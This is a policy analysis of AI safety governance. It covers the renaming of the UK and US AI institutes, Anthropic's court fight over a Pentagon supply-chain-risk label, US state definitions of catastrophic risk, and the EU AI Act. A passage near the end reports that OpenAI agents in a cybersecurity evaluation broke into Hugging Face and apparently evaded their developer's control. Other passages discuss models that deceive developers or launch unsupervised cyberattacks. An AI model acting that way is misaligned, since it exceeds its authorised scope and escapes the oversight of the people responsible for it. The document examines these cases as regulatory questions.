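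Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, to explain who would take over the missing work. His own department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told Onwurah that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country should not ignore this.

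By Habli's test, a model that escapes human control with no attacker involved is a safety problem, so the Security Institute still does safety work. It also covers fraud, which Habli would call a security matter. The new name therefore does not describe the institute's new remit very well. In the press release, a minister excluded unfair loan decisions from the remit and included fraud, but readers could not have learned this from the name alone.

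The institute seems to have kept publishing much as before. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists the institute's evaluation reports, its open-source testing software, Inspect, and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. The paper judges this record more transparent than any voluntary scheme. But it finds that the name change put civil society's concerns outside the institute's scope, leaving the people affected with fewer ways to challenge its work.

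The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military use of frontier models. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks. AI Now's objection is best understood as a prediction that an institute working closely with the defence establishment will come to share its priorities.

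### The American institute

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is vaguer than the British release about what work was ending. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He named no research that would stop, and did not mention bias or loss of control.

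The centre kept its place in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, its voluntary agreements with developers, and the job of evaluating models for risks to national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It had already been doing this work under its old name and the previous president. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which argues that a national-security framing weakens limits on risk, cites a taskforce on national-security testing that the centre set up in November 2024.

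Most of the change came from the duties Lutnick added. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and act as the industry's main contact in government. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure that the United States dominated international standards.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The statement supports both readings, since the centre keeps the weapons and cyber tests but now also promotes American industry. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a leading American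 model, publishing the result would serve the purpose of testing but might harm the industry it is meant to promote. Lutnick did not rank the two purposes, so the centre has the problem that Tucker saw in the SEC.

### Whether anyone had fixed the mandate

Neither Kyle nor Lutnick asked a legislature to vote on the change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the British institute's mandate within 15 months and notes that Parliament had passed no frontier AI law by early 2026. Critics of a safety mandate could fairly say that the word "safety" had not committed either institute to anything.

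But this shows only that nobody had fixed the mandate in law, and leaves open whether a legislature could. Both institutes sit inside government departments and answer to ministers. Neither had the statutory objective that Tucker asks for, so a minister could redirect either one with a speech, whatever its name.

A statute that said only "ensure AI safety" would not have helped much, though. Kyle would have needed Parliament's consent to change the statutory purpose to "security", but because the act would not have listed specific harms, he could still have told the institute to ignore bias.

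The renamings also provide some evidence against the critics, because both governments kept testing for weapons and cyber risks under the new names, even though the governing party had changed in each country since the institutes began. This narrow purpose comes closer to passing Tucker's test of settled preferences than "AI safety" as a whole. A legislature that wrote it into law would be recording what ministers of different parties already agree on.

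The depth of the agreement is uncertain. Developers accept the institutes' tests voluntarily, so neither government has yet had to back an order that kept a profitable model off the market. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify safety claims, argues that governments are retreating from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Its evidence includes both renamings and the themes of the international summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. The paper acknowledges that each change had its own cause. Its claim is about how governments present the subject in public, which can change while the testing continues.

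Recent American proposals have adopted the word "security". In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security that lets developers voluntarily share models before release so the government can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the order alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from the same month that would give CAISI statutory duties for the first time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July, would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules under the bill. Despite that title, the bill defines the harms it covers to include those from a model that evades its developer's control with no adversary involved, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

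### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, treated Anthropic's safeguards as a security risk. American defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

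Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called both uses unsafe, but for different reasons. Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave, which is a familiar kind of argument in safety engineering. On surveillance, it worried partly that Claude might collect more information than its user intended. But it also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That concern is about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and it would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

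The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, appealed to safety too. He wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops", and that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Critics of a broad AI safety mandate say much the same about unelected regulators. The comparison is imperfect because the Department could change suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that it had many other vendors, but a company cannot choose another regulator.

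Besides changing vendor, Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused his final demand, that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department shut a supplier out of sensitive procurement. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, later told judges that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well draw new red lines (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case from outside government, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely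 on.

The Department had used two laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. The law before the California court defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August the court ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. Anthropic could not access a model once the Department had deployed it, and the Department tested each new model before using it. The court also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which counted against the officials.

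The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use, among other things. On 25 September, two of three appeals judges upheld the exclusion under this law in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic's lack of an off switch did not change the outcome, because the company could still shape each new version through training, and the Department could not keep using old versions indefinitely.

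Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", meant something deceptive and subversive, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals majority said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower definition. The courts do disagree about Anthropic's speech. Katsas found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and pointed out that the Department had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, when Anthropic was already campaigning for limits on AI (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*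 (2026)).

The choice between "an adversary" and "any person" did much to determine whether an openly declared safeguard could count as a threat, so a legislature can settle a good deal through its definitions. Replacing "safety" with "security" does not settle the same questions, since three judges could not agree on what "manipulate" covered in a law that was plainly about security. A regulator with a mandate as broad as the 2018 law could treat as a risk the same restrictions that a safety regulator would want developers to build in. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

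On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in the second half of November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

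## How US laws and bills define catastrophic risk

Since 2024, American legislators have tried to define which AI disasters they want to prevent. Their definitions matter more than whether a law's title says "safety" or "security". California, New York and Illinois now share a definition of "catastrophic risk", and a federal bill uses a close variant. Roughly, the term means the risk that one of the most capable models will contribute, in one of three listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

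None of the three states has made preventing catastrophic risk a regulator's single objective. Their laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage the risk and to report serious incidents. But a legislature could copy the definition of catastrophic risk into a regulator's mandate, so its wording is a good guide to how much elected politicians can decide themselves if they write more than "ensure AI safety".

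### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

In August 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
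- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The last item on its list of harms would also have let whoever applied the law add others that legislators had not named, which partly defeats the purpose of a list.

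Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting in part that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill that relied on transparency. The July draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), set the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". It had no clause for other grave harms.

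By September legislators had widened the bill by halving the casualty threshold to 50 people, but most of their other changes narrowed it. In a second analysis of SB 53, the committee listed these narrowing changes, including tighter definitions and several new exemptions, as responses to the bill's opponents. The lower threshold is not on that list.

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". It also dropped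 a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). The same month, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the same numbers but changes the clause about weapons.

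| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | No. A series of cyberattacks counts |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | No. A "scheme, or course of conduct" counts |
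| Original RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | No |
| SB 53 as signed in September 2025, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, to property | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, bill of July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, to property | Yes |

### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

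The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats serious injuries the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold but one that kills 50 does not. The law also does not combine casualties with property damage. An explosion that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, though most people would probably think it worse than 51 serious injuries.

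Any threshold produces odd results near the line. This one also contains a judgement about how lives compare with property. Either kind of loss is enough by itself, so the law never tells anyone to trade one for the other. But it treats 51 casualties and $1 billion of damage as events of the same order, which puts

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 51 ≈ $19.6 million

of property beside each casualty. In the July 2025 draft, with a threshold of 101 people, the figure was about $9.9 million. By lowering the number of people and leaving the money alone, California's legislators roughly doubled the weight of a casualty relative to property.

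Measuring damage in dollars also affects who gets protection. A fire that destroys 1,000 houses worth $1 million each causes $1 billion in damage, but in a poor district where houses are worth $100,000, it would have to destroy 10,000 to cause the same amount. Tucker reserves this kind of distributional choice for politicians, and politicians did make this one, though perhaps unintentionally.

All the enacted versions exclude falls in the value of equity, meaning company shares. A successful new model could easily cut a competitor's market value by more than $1 billion, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Other financial losses are not excluded, so if a model acting by itself stole $1.2 billion from bank accounts, the loss would be large enough to count even if nobody was hurt.

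### A single incident

Legislators gave concentrated harm priority over harm that builds up slowly by requiring a single incident. People disagree about whether it should have priority even when the totals are equal, as with the two imaginary systems that each caused 0.1 expected deaths a year. Any regulator that uses the states' definition adopts the legislators' priority. A system that killed one person a week in separate incidents would not meet the definition, even after two years and 104 deaths.

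SB 1047 had instead allowed damage from several cyberattacks to be counted together. The June 2024 version referred to "multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the final bill referred to a series of attacks.

The laws do not define "incident", so some cases remain unclear. Suppose a model runs a fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over six months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The developer's lawyer would call this 600,000 incidents, and a state attorney general would call it one. Under the July 2025 draft, the attorney general would have had the better argument, because the fraud is plainly a "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words, and the developer's lawyer could cite the removal to argue that each theft is a separate incident.

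### Three routes to catastrophe

A large enough incident counts only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or one of a few serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The list covers both deliberate attacks and failures with no attacker, so a regulator that adopted it would not have to decide what "safety" or "security" means.

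The Assembly committee explained the choice of routes by "marginal risk", a standard it took from experts Newsom had commissioned after the veto. They advised policymakers to ask whether AI models create risks beyond what society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee said each route involves something that used to require an expert. For example, a search engine can direct someone to papers about deadly pathogens, but a model can combine the papers' contents and guide the person through making a pathogen. Under this reasoning, developers are answerable for the risk their models add, however large the existing risk.

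The federal FRONTIER Act requires assistance "that is not publicly available", whereas the state laws require "expert-level assistance". A regulator applying the federal wording would have to judge whether people could have found the help elsewhere, rather than how good it was. Poor advice that nobody had ever published might therefore meet the federal standard but not the states'. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list without defining them.

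Besides cyberattacks, the part of the definition that deals with crimes covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model's conduct counts if it would have been one of these four crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". That test is awkward because murder normally depends on the killer's state of mind, and the law does not explain how to find a state of mind in software.

A more serious consequence is that the definition, on its most natural reading, leaves out ordinary accidents. If a hospital group let a model set drug doses, a fault could lead it to give 60 patients a fatal dose in one night. Those deaths would fall outside the definition because the model would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a nurse who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. Yet an unintended failure that kills patients is a very clear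 example of a safety problem. SB 1047 was broader because it included crimes that require only recklessness or gross negligence. Legislators who wanted a regulator to prevent large-scale ordinary accidents would have to add a fourth route.

### What the definition excludes

Besides falls in share prices, the definition excludes three things.

One exclusion is for information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. SB 1047 had a narrower exclusion, which applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. A method published in an obscure journal might be publicly available but hard for an ordinary person to get, so the later wording probably favors developers more. How much it excludes depends largely on what counts as "substantially similar". A model could turn 30 scattered papers into one clear set of instructions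 that isn't publicly available, even though each fact in it is. The committee's remarks about search engines suggest that legislators meant to cover such a case.

The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, but not by state police forces or foreign armies. This exclusion is a choice about whose conduct a state will treat as dangerous and has little to do with how much harm the conduct does.

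The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems only to reassure developers.

### Foreseeable, material, materially contribute

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to an incident. The laws explain none of these words.

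"Foreseeable" could mean what the developer's staff expected, what a careful expert would have expected, or what someone could have worked out with enough time and testing. These may differ widely for a new model whose abilities surprise its developers.

"Material" presumably excludes risks that are too small to matter, but the laws set no probability threshold. Suppose three engineers estimate the yearly chance that a model helps cause an attack at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Most people would call the first risk material. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about the other two, partly over how much risk people should have to live with.

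The law does not specify how much a model must help to "materially contribute" to a harm. If a model saves a terrorist group six months on a weapon it would have built anyway, the model has contributed something, but it is unclear whether that is enough. SB 1047 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", which is arguably a higher bar, because "enabled" suggests that the harm would not have happened without the model.

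In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to SB 53's protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They called the terms inherently subjective and asked for a clearly defined standard.

Unlike "safety", however, these words are vague only at the borderline, as Waldron's "blue" is. A regulator could stretch "material" to cover a 1-in-a-million chance of a biological attack, but not biased hiring software, because the rest of the definition rules that out. The definition therefore leaves mostly questions of degree for someone else to decide.

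In the three states, the developer usually decides how to interpret the definition. A large developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the committee stressed that SB 53 sets no particular standard for them. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own published framework, and a court might then have to interpret the definition. So far, the gaps in the wording have given power mostly to companies, over which voters have even less influence than they have over unelected regulators.

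### Five test cases

The clauses are easier to judge when applied together to a particular case. Four of the cases below are invented and one is real. Each involves a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because otherwise none of the laws would apply.

**Chatbot users.** In a hypothetical case, 60 people take their own lives over three years after a companion chatbot encouraged them. The number is high enough, but the deaths came from separate conversations, so they are not a single incident. They also don't fit easily into any of the routes in the definition, because the chatbot did not escape anyone's control, and a person who did the same might be guilty of a crime, but probably not of murder. The attorney general could have made a better case under SB 1047, which covered aiding and abetting a crime and did not require a single incident, but would still have had to persuade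 a court that 60 deaths over three years are "mass casualties". A regulator whose mandate was the definition in the present laws would have no reason to look at companion chatbots, even if they caused far more deaths than any weapon made with a model's help.

**Wrongful benefit denials.** A state welfare office uses a model to decide claims, and a faulty update leads it to refuse 200,000 families an average of $6,000 each. They lose

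200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion.

One update might count as a single incident. It is less clear whether an unpaid benefit is "property", which the laws define only as tangible or intangible property. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made this question easier, since an unpaid claimant has plainly lost a right to money. The case fails either way, because refusing a claim by mistake is not theft and the model was doing the job that officials gave it. Under these laws, poor families' loss of $1.2 billion is therefore not a catastrophe, although a theft of the same amount from bank accounts would be.

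Suppose the US military uses a model to choose targets, and a mistaken strike kills 80 civilians. If the strike was lawful, the exclusion for federal activity applies, however many people died. If it was unlawful, the exclusion does not apply, but the strike must still fit one of the routes to harm in the definition. An officer's check and approval of the target would probably count as meaningful human oversight. If no one checked it, a court would have to decide whether a human who made the same mistake in war would have committed murder. A developer must also assess the risk in advance, when it cannot know whether a future strike will be lawful and so whether the exclusion will apply.

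California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. These laws therefore largely do not cover autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, the subjects of the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. An allied country's army would not be exempt for the same strike.

If a model acting without supervision shut down a regional power grid in January and 70 people died of cold, the case would clearly fit the definition. It would be a cyberattack without human oversight that killed more than 50 people in a single incident.

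Small changes to the scenario alter the result. If a criminal directs the attack and approves each step, the model has had human oversight, because the state definitions do not limit "oversight" to people with good intentions. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and SB 1047 covered precise instructions for one, but the enacted laws do not clearly cover either kind of help. The FRONTIER Act might, if a regulator accepted that the attack software was a "cyber weapon". If instead nobody dies, but the attack ruins $200 million of equipment and businesses lose $3 billion in sales, the loss reaches $1 billion only if lost sales are a "loss of property", which the laws do not make clear.

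In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their conduct matches two of the routes, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and probably also an evasion of OpenAI's control. But the harm was too small to qualify, because the agents apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

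An incident that hurts nobody can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers what a model might do. The laws address such warnings through a second term, "critical safety incident", which covers the events that developers must report. In the three states, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of their hacking, not their honesty, so lawyers could argue about whether they met that last condition.

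The FRONTIER Act would remove much of the doubt, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured. SB 1047 would probably also have covered the break-in, because it counted a model doing something its user had not asked for that increased the risk of critical harm. California's legislators had narrowed SB 53's list of incidents to those that do actual harm, which the committee named among the changes made for the bill's opponents. A state may therefore not hear about a near miss until a similar event injures someone. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Even if a court agrees that the break-in was foreseeable, that would satisfy only one part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

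### How much the shared wording proves

Lawyers who compared the state laws found hardly any difference between their definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the New York and California definitions as the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to both. A supporter of a narrow safety objective could take this as evidence that such an objective can be written and that legislators broadly agree on its content.

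The four groups of legislators who arrived at 50 people and $1 billion did not work separately, so their matching figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they would otherwise be. Cooley describes New York's definition as copied from California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The same sentence appears in a bill before the Illinois General Assembly that is separate from SB 315. The Daily Herald reported that SB 315 followed the Californian and New York models.

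Agreement between the laws may mean little on some points, such as the threshold of 50 deaths. New York's legislators had chosen 100, and they lowered it to 50 in a set of amendments that mostly brought their law into line with California's. This had practical benefits, because the same few companies have to comply in every state, and Morrison Foerster expected the changes to ease that burden. The change therefore doesn't show that the legislators came to see 50 deaths as the right threshold for a catastrophe.

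California's wording was the result of bargaining. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so SB 53's sponsors had strong reason to accept what his office wanted.

The states' agreement on a definition is still some evidence of consensus, even though it was copied. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and set higher penalties for repeated violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* added yearly independent audits, which neither of the other states requires. Legislators who were willing to depart from California on these points could have departed from its definition too. New York's original definition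 already resembled the one that replaced it, covering mass-casualty weapons and crimes by unsupervised models, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. Every version between 2024 and 2026 included those weapons and crimes, though the details changed considerably.

Copying also matters less to the claim that a narrow objective *can* be written, because one workable definition is enough to prove it. The test cases suggest that this definition divides responsibilities fairly well. It excludes the chatbot deaths and the benefit denials and includes the unsupervised grid attack. The doubtful cases depend on particular words that a legislature could amend.

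It is harder to predict how well the definition would work as a regulator's mandate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency as a starting point. Transparency rules don't need a very precise definition, because a developer that misjudges what is "material" only publishes a slightly different document. If a regulator could order the same developer to withdraw a profitable model, the company would have reason to contest the definition's exact wording. California's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027, so outsiders have had little chance to see how officials use the definition even for its present purpose. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the definition more heavily, since assessors would have to judge whether developers had achieved "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation.

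### The harms left out

Critics can also say that legislators agreed so easily because they left out everything they might have argued about. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this criticism. It lists bias, invasions of privacy, deepfakes and job losses among the risks of frontier models, and says some of these have already had real-world effects. It describes loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as less established and still a matter of scientific debate. SB 53's definition covers these less established risks but leaves out most of the harms that people already suffer.

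The definition is also close to large developers' existing practice. Anthropic said it supported SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed. Silva and Oduro found that most companies' frameworks had no trigger for discriminatory harm, so a law built around those frameworks was unlikely to have one either. Legislators could have chosen differently about which harms matter, but they mostly confirmed an existing choice. This does not show that the industry wrote the definition, and OpenAI and several business associations opposed the bill.

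The charge is weaker as an objection to narrow objectives in general, because people the definition leaves out can at least tell which politicians to blame. All three state laws also keep developers' other legal duties in force, so complying with them doesn't permit a company to discriminate. Some organisations with broader worries, including Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and the California Federation of Labor Unions, supported SB 53 despite its narrow definition. The bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster may have helped win them over, but their support still counts against the idea that only a vague clause can hold such a coalition together.

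A narrow law can still block a broader one. SB 53 bars Californian cities from making new rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could still act on bias. The Illinois act makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, so a city there could not require checks for discrimination in those models, even though the act does nothing about discrimination.

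## How the EU AI Act puts several objectives into one law

The American definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination. The European Union (EU) tried to cover both kinds of harm in its AI Act of 2024, which protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety. But the Act does not list the harms that developers of the most capable models must look for. Appointed experts listed them later in a Code of Practice. Their first two drafts required developers to look for large-scale discrimination, but the third made this optional.

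### One purpose clause, several purposes

Under Article 1, the EU AI Act is meant to improve the EU's single market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while supporting innovation and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

Tucker wants an agency's objectives strictly ranked if it has more than one, but Article 1 does not rank its objectives. Protection and "supporting innovation" both depend on the word "while", so the grammar gives them the same standing, even though "while" could be read as making protection a condition that the market has to meet.

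The clause relies on a very broad idea of harm, which the Act's preamble says can be physical, psychological, societal or economic. This goes well beyond safety engineers' traditional list and covers both a wrongly refused benefit claim and an engineered epidemic.

The market comes first partly because the EU feared that each country would write its own AI rules and split the market. Legislators therefore modelled much of the Act on European product-safety law, which sets common requirements that goods such as toys and lifts must meet before they go on sale.

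### What each tier settles

The Act sorts AI into tiers, and legislators decided much more in some tiers than in others.

Elected politicians went furthest with the practices they banned for "unacceptable risk". These include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The politicians chose which practices to ban, but officials still have to interpret the bans. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines on them in February 2025.

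The high-risk tier covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. The software that wrongly refused 200,000 families their benefits fell outside the American definition of catastrophe, but it would clearly fall within this tier. Legislators chose the uses but mostly left others to decide how safe each system must be.

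A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The Act classifies the most capable as models "with systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. The legislators did not settle exactly which harms count for these models or how much risk is acceptable.

### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot remove and give the people who deploy the system the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

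The article does not specify who makes this judgement. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer makes it first. For most of the listed uses, the developer also certifies its own compliance without an outside inspector. European standards bodies, which are private organisations, are writing technical standards for these systems. A developer that follows the officially recognised standards will be presumed to have met the requirements they cover.

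National authorities can investigate later, and Article 82 lets them order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. A public body can therefore overrule the developer, but only if it examines the system.

### Whether product-safety law can weigh rights

*The European Union’s AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, objects that many of the Act's central provisions hand critical regulatory tasks to AI developers without adequate oversight or redress. A related objection is that a method designed for hazards cannot deal properly with rights.

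Imagine a hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women 3 percentage points more often than equally qualified men. If 10,000 qualified women apply, the gap costs

10,000 × 0.03 = 300 women

a fair chance. The developer retrains the tool and cuts the gap to 1 point, or 100 women. A safety engineer would ask whether a further reduction is feasible and, if not, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A discrimination lawyer would ask whether the employer can justify how the tool treated those 100 women. None of them has any less of a complaint because the total used to be 300.

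Defenders of the Act reply that discrimination law still applies, so a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable does not make an employer's conduct lawful. They add that most rights are not absolute, and that courts already weigh them against other aims by asking whether an interference is proportionate. They also point to some tools in the Act that ordinary product law lacks. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, and authorities that protect those rights can demand a developer's documents. If technical standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own specifications.

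These replies largely answer the charge that the Act turns discrimination into a tolerable side effect. They are less effective against the handbook chapter's objection about who decides what is tolerable. The company that judges whether a gap is acceptable also has an interest in selling the tool, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the gap existed.

### The definition of systemic risk

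Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

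This definition names broad kinds of harm and describes their size only as "significant". Unlike the American states' definition, it has no threshold of deaths or damage, no requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and no list of ways a disaster could happen.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

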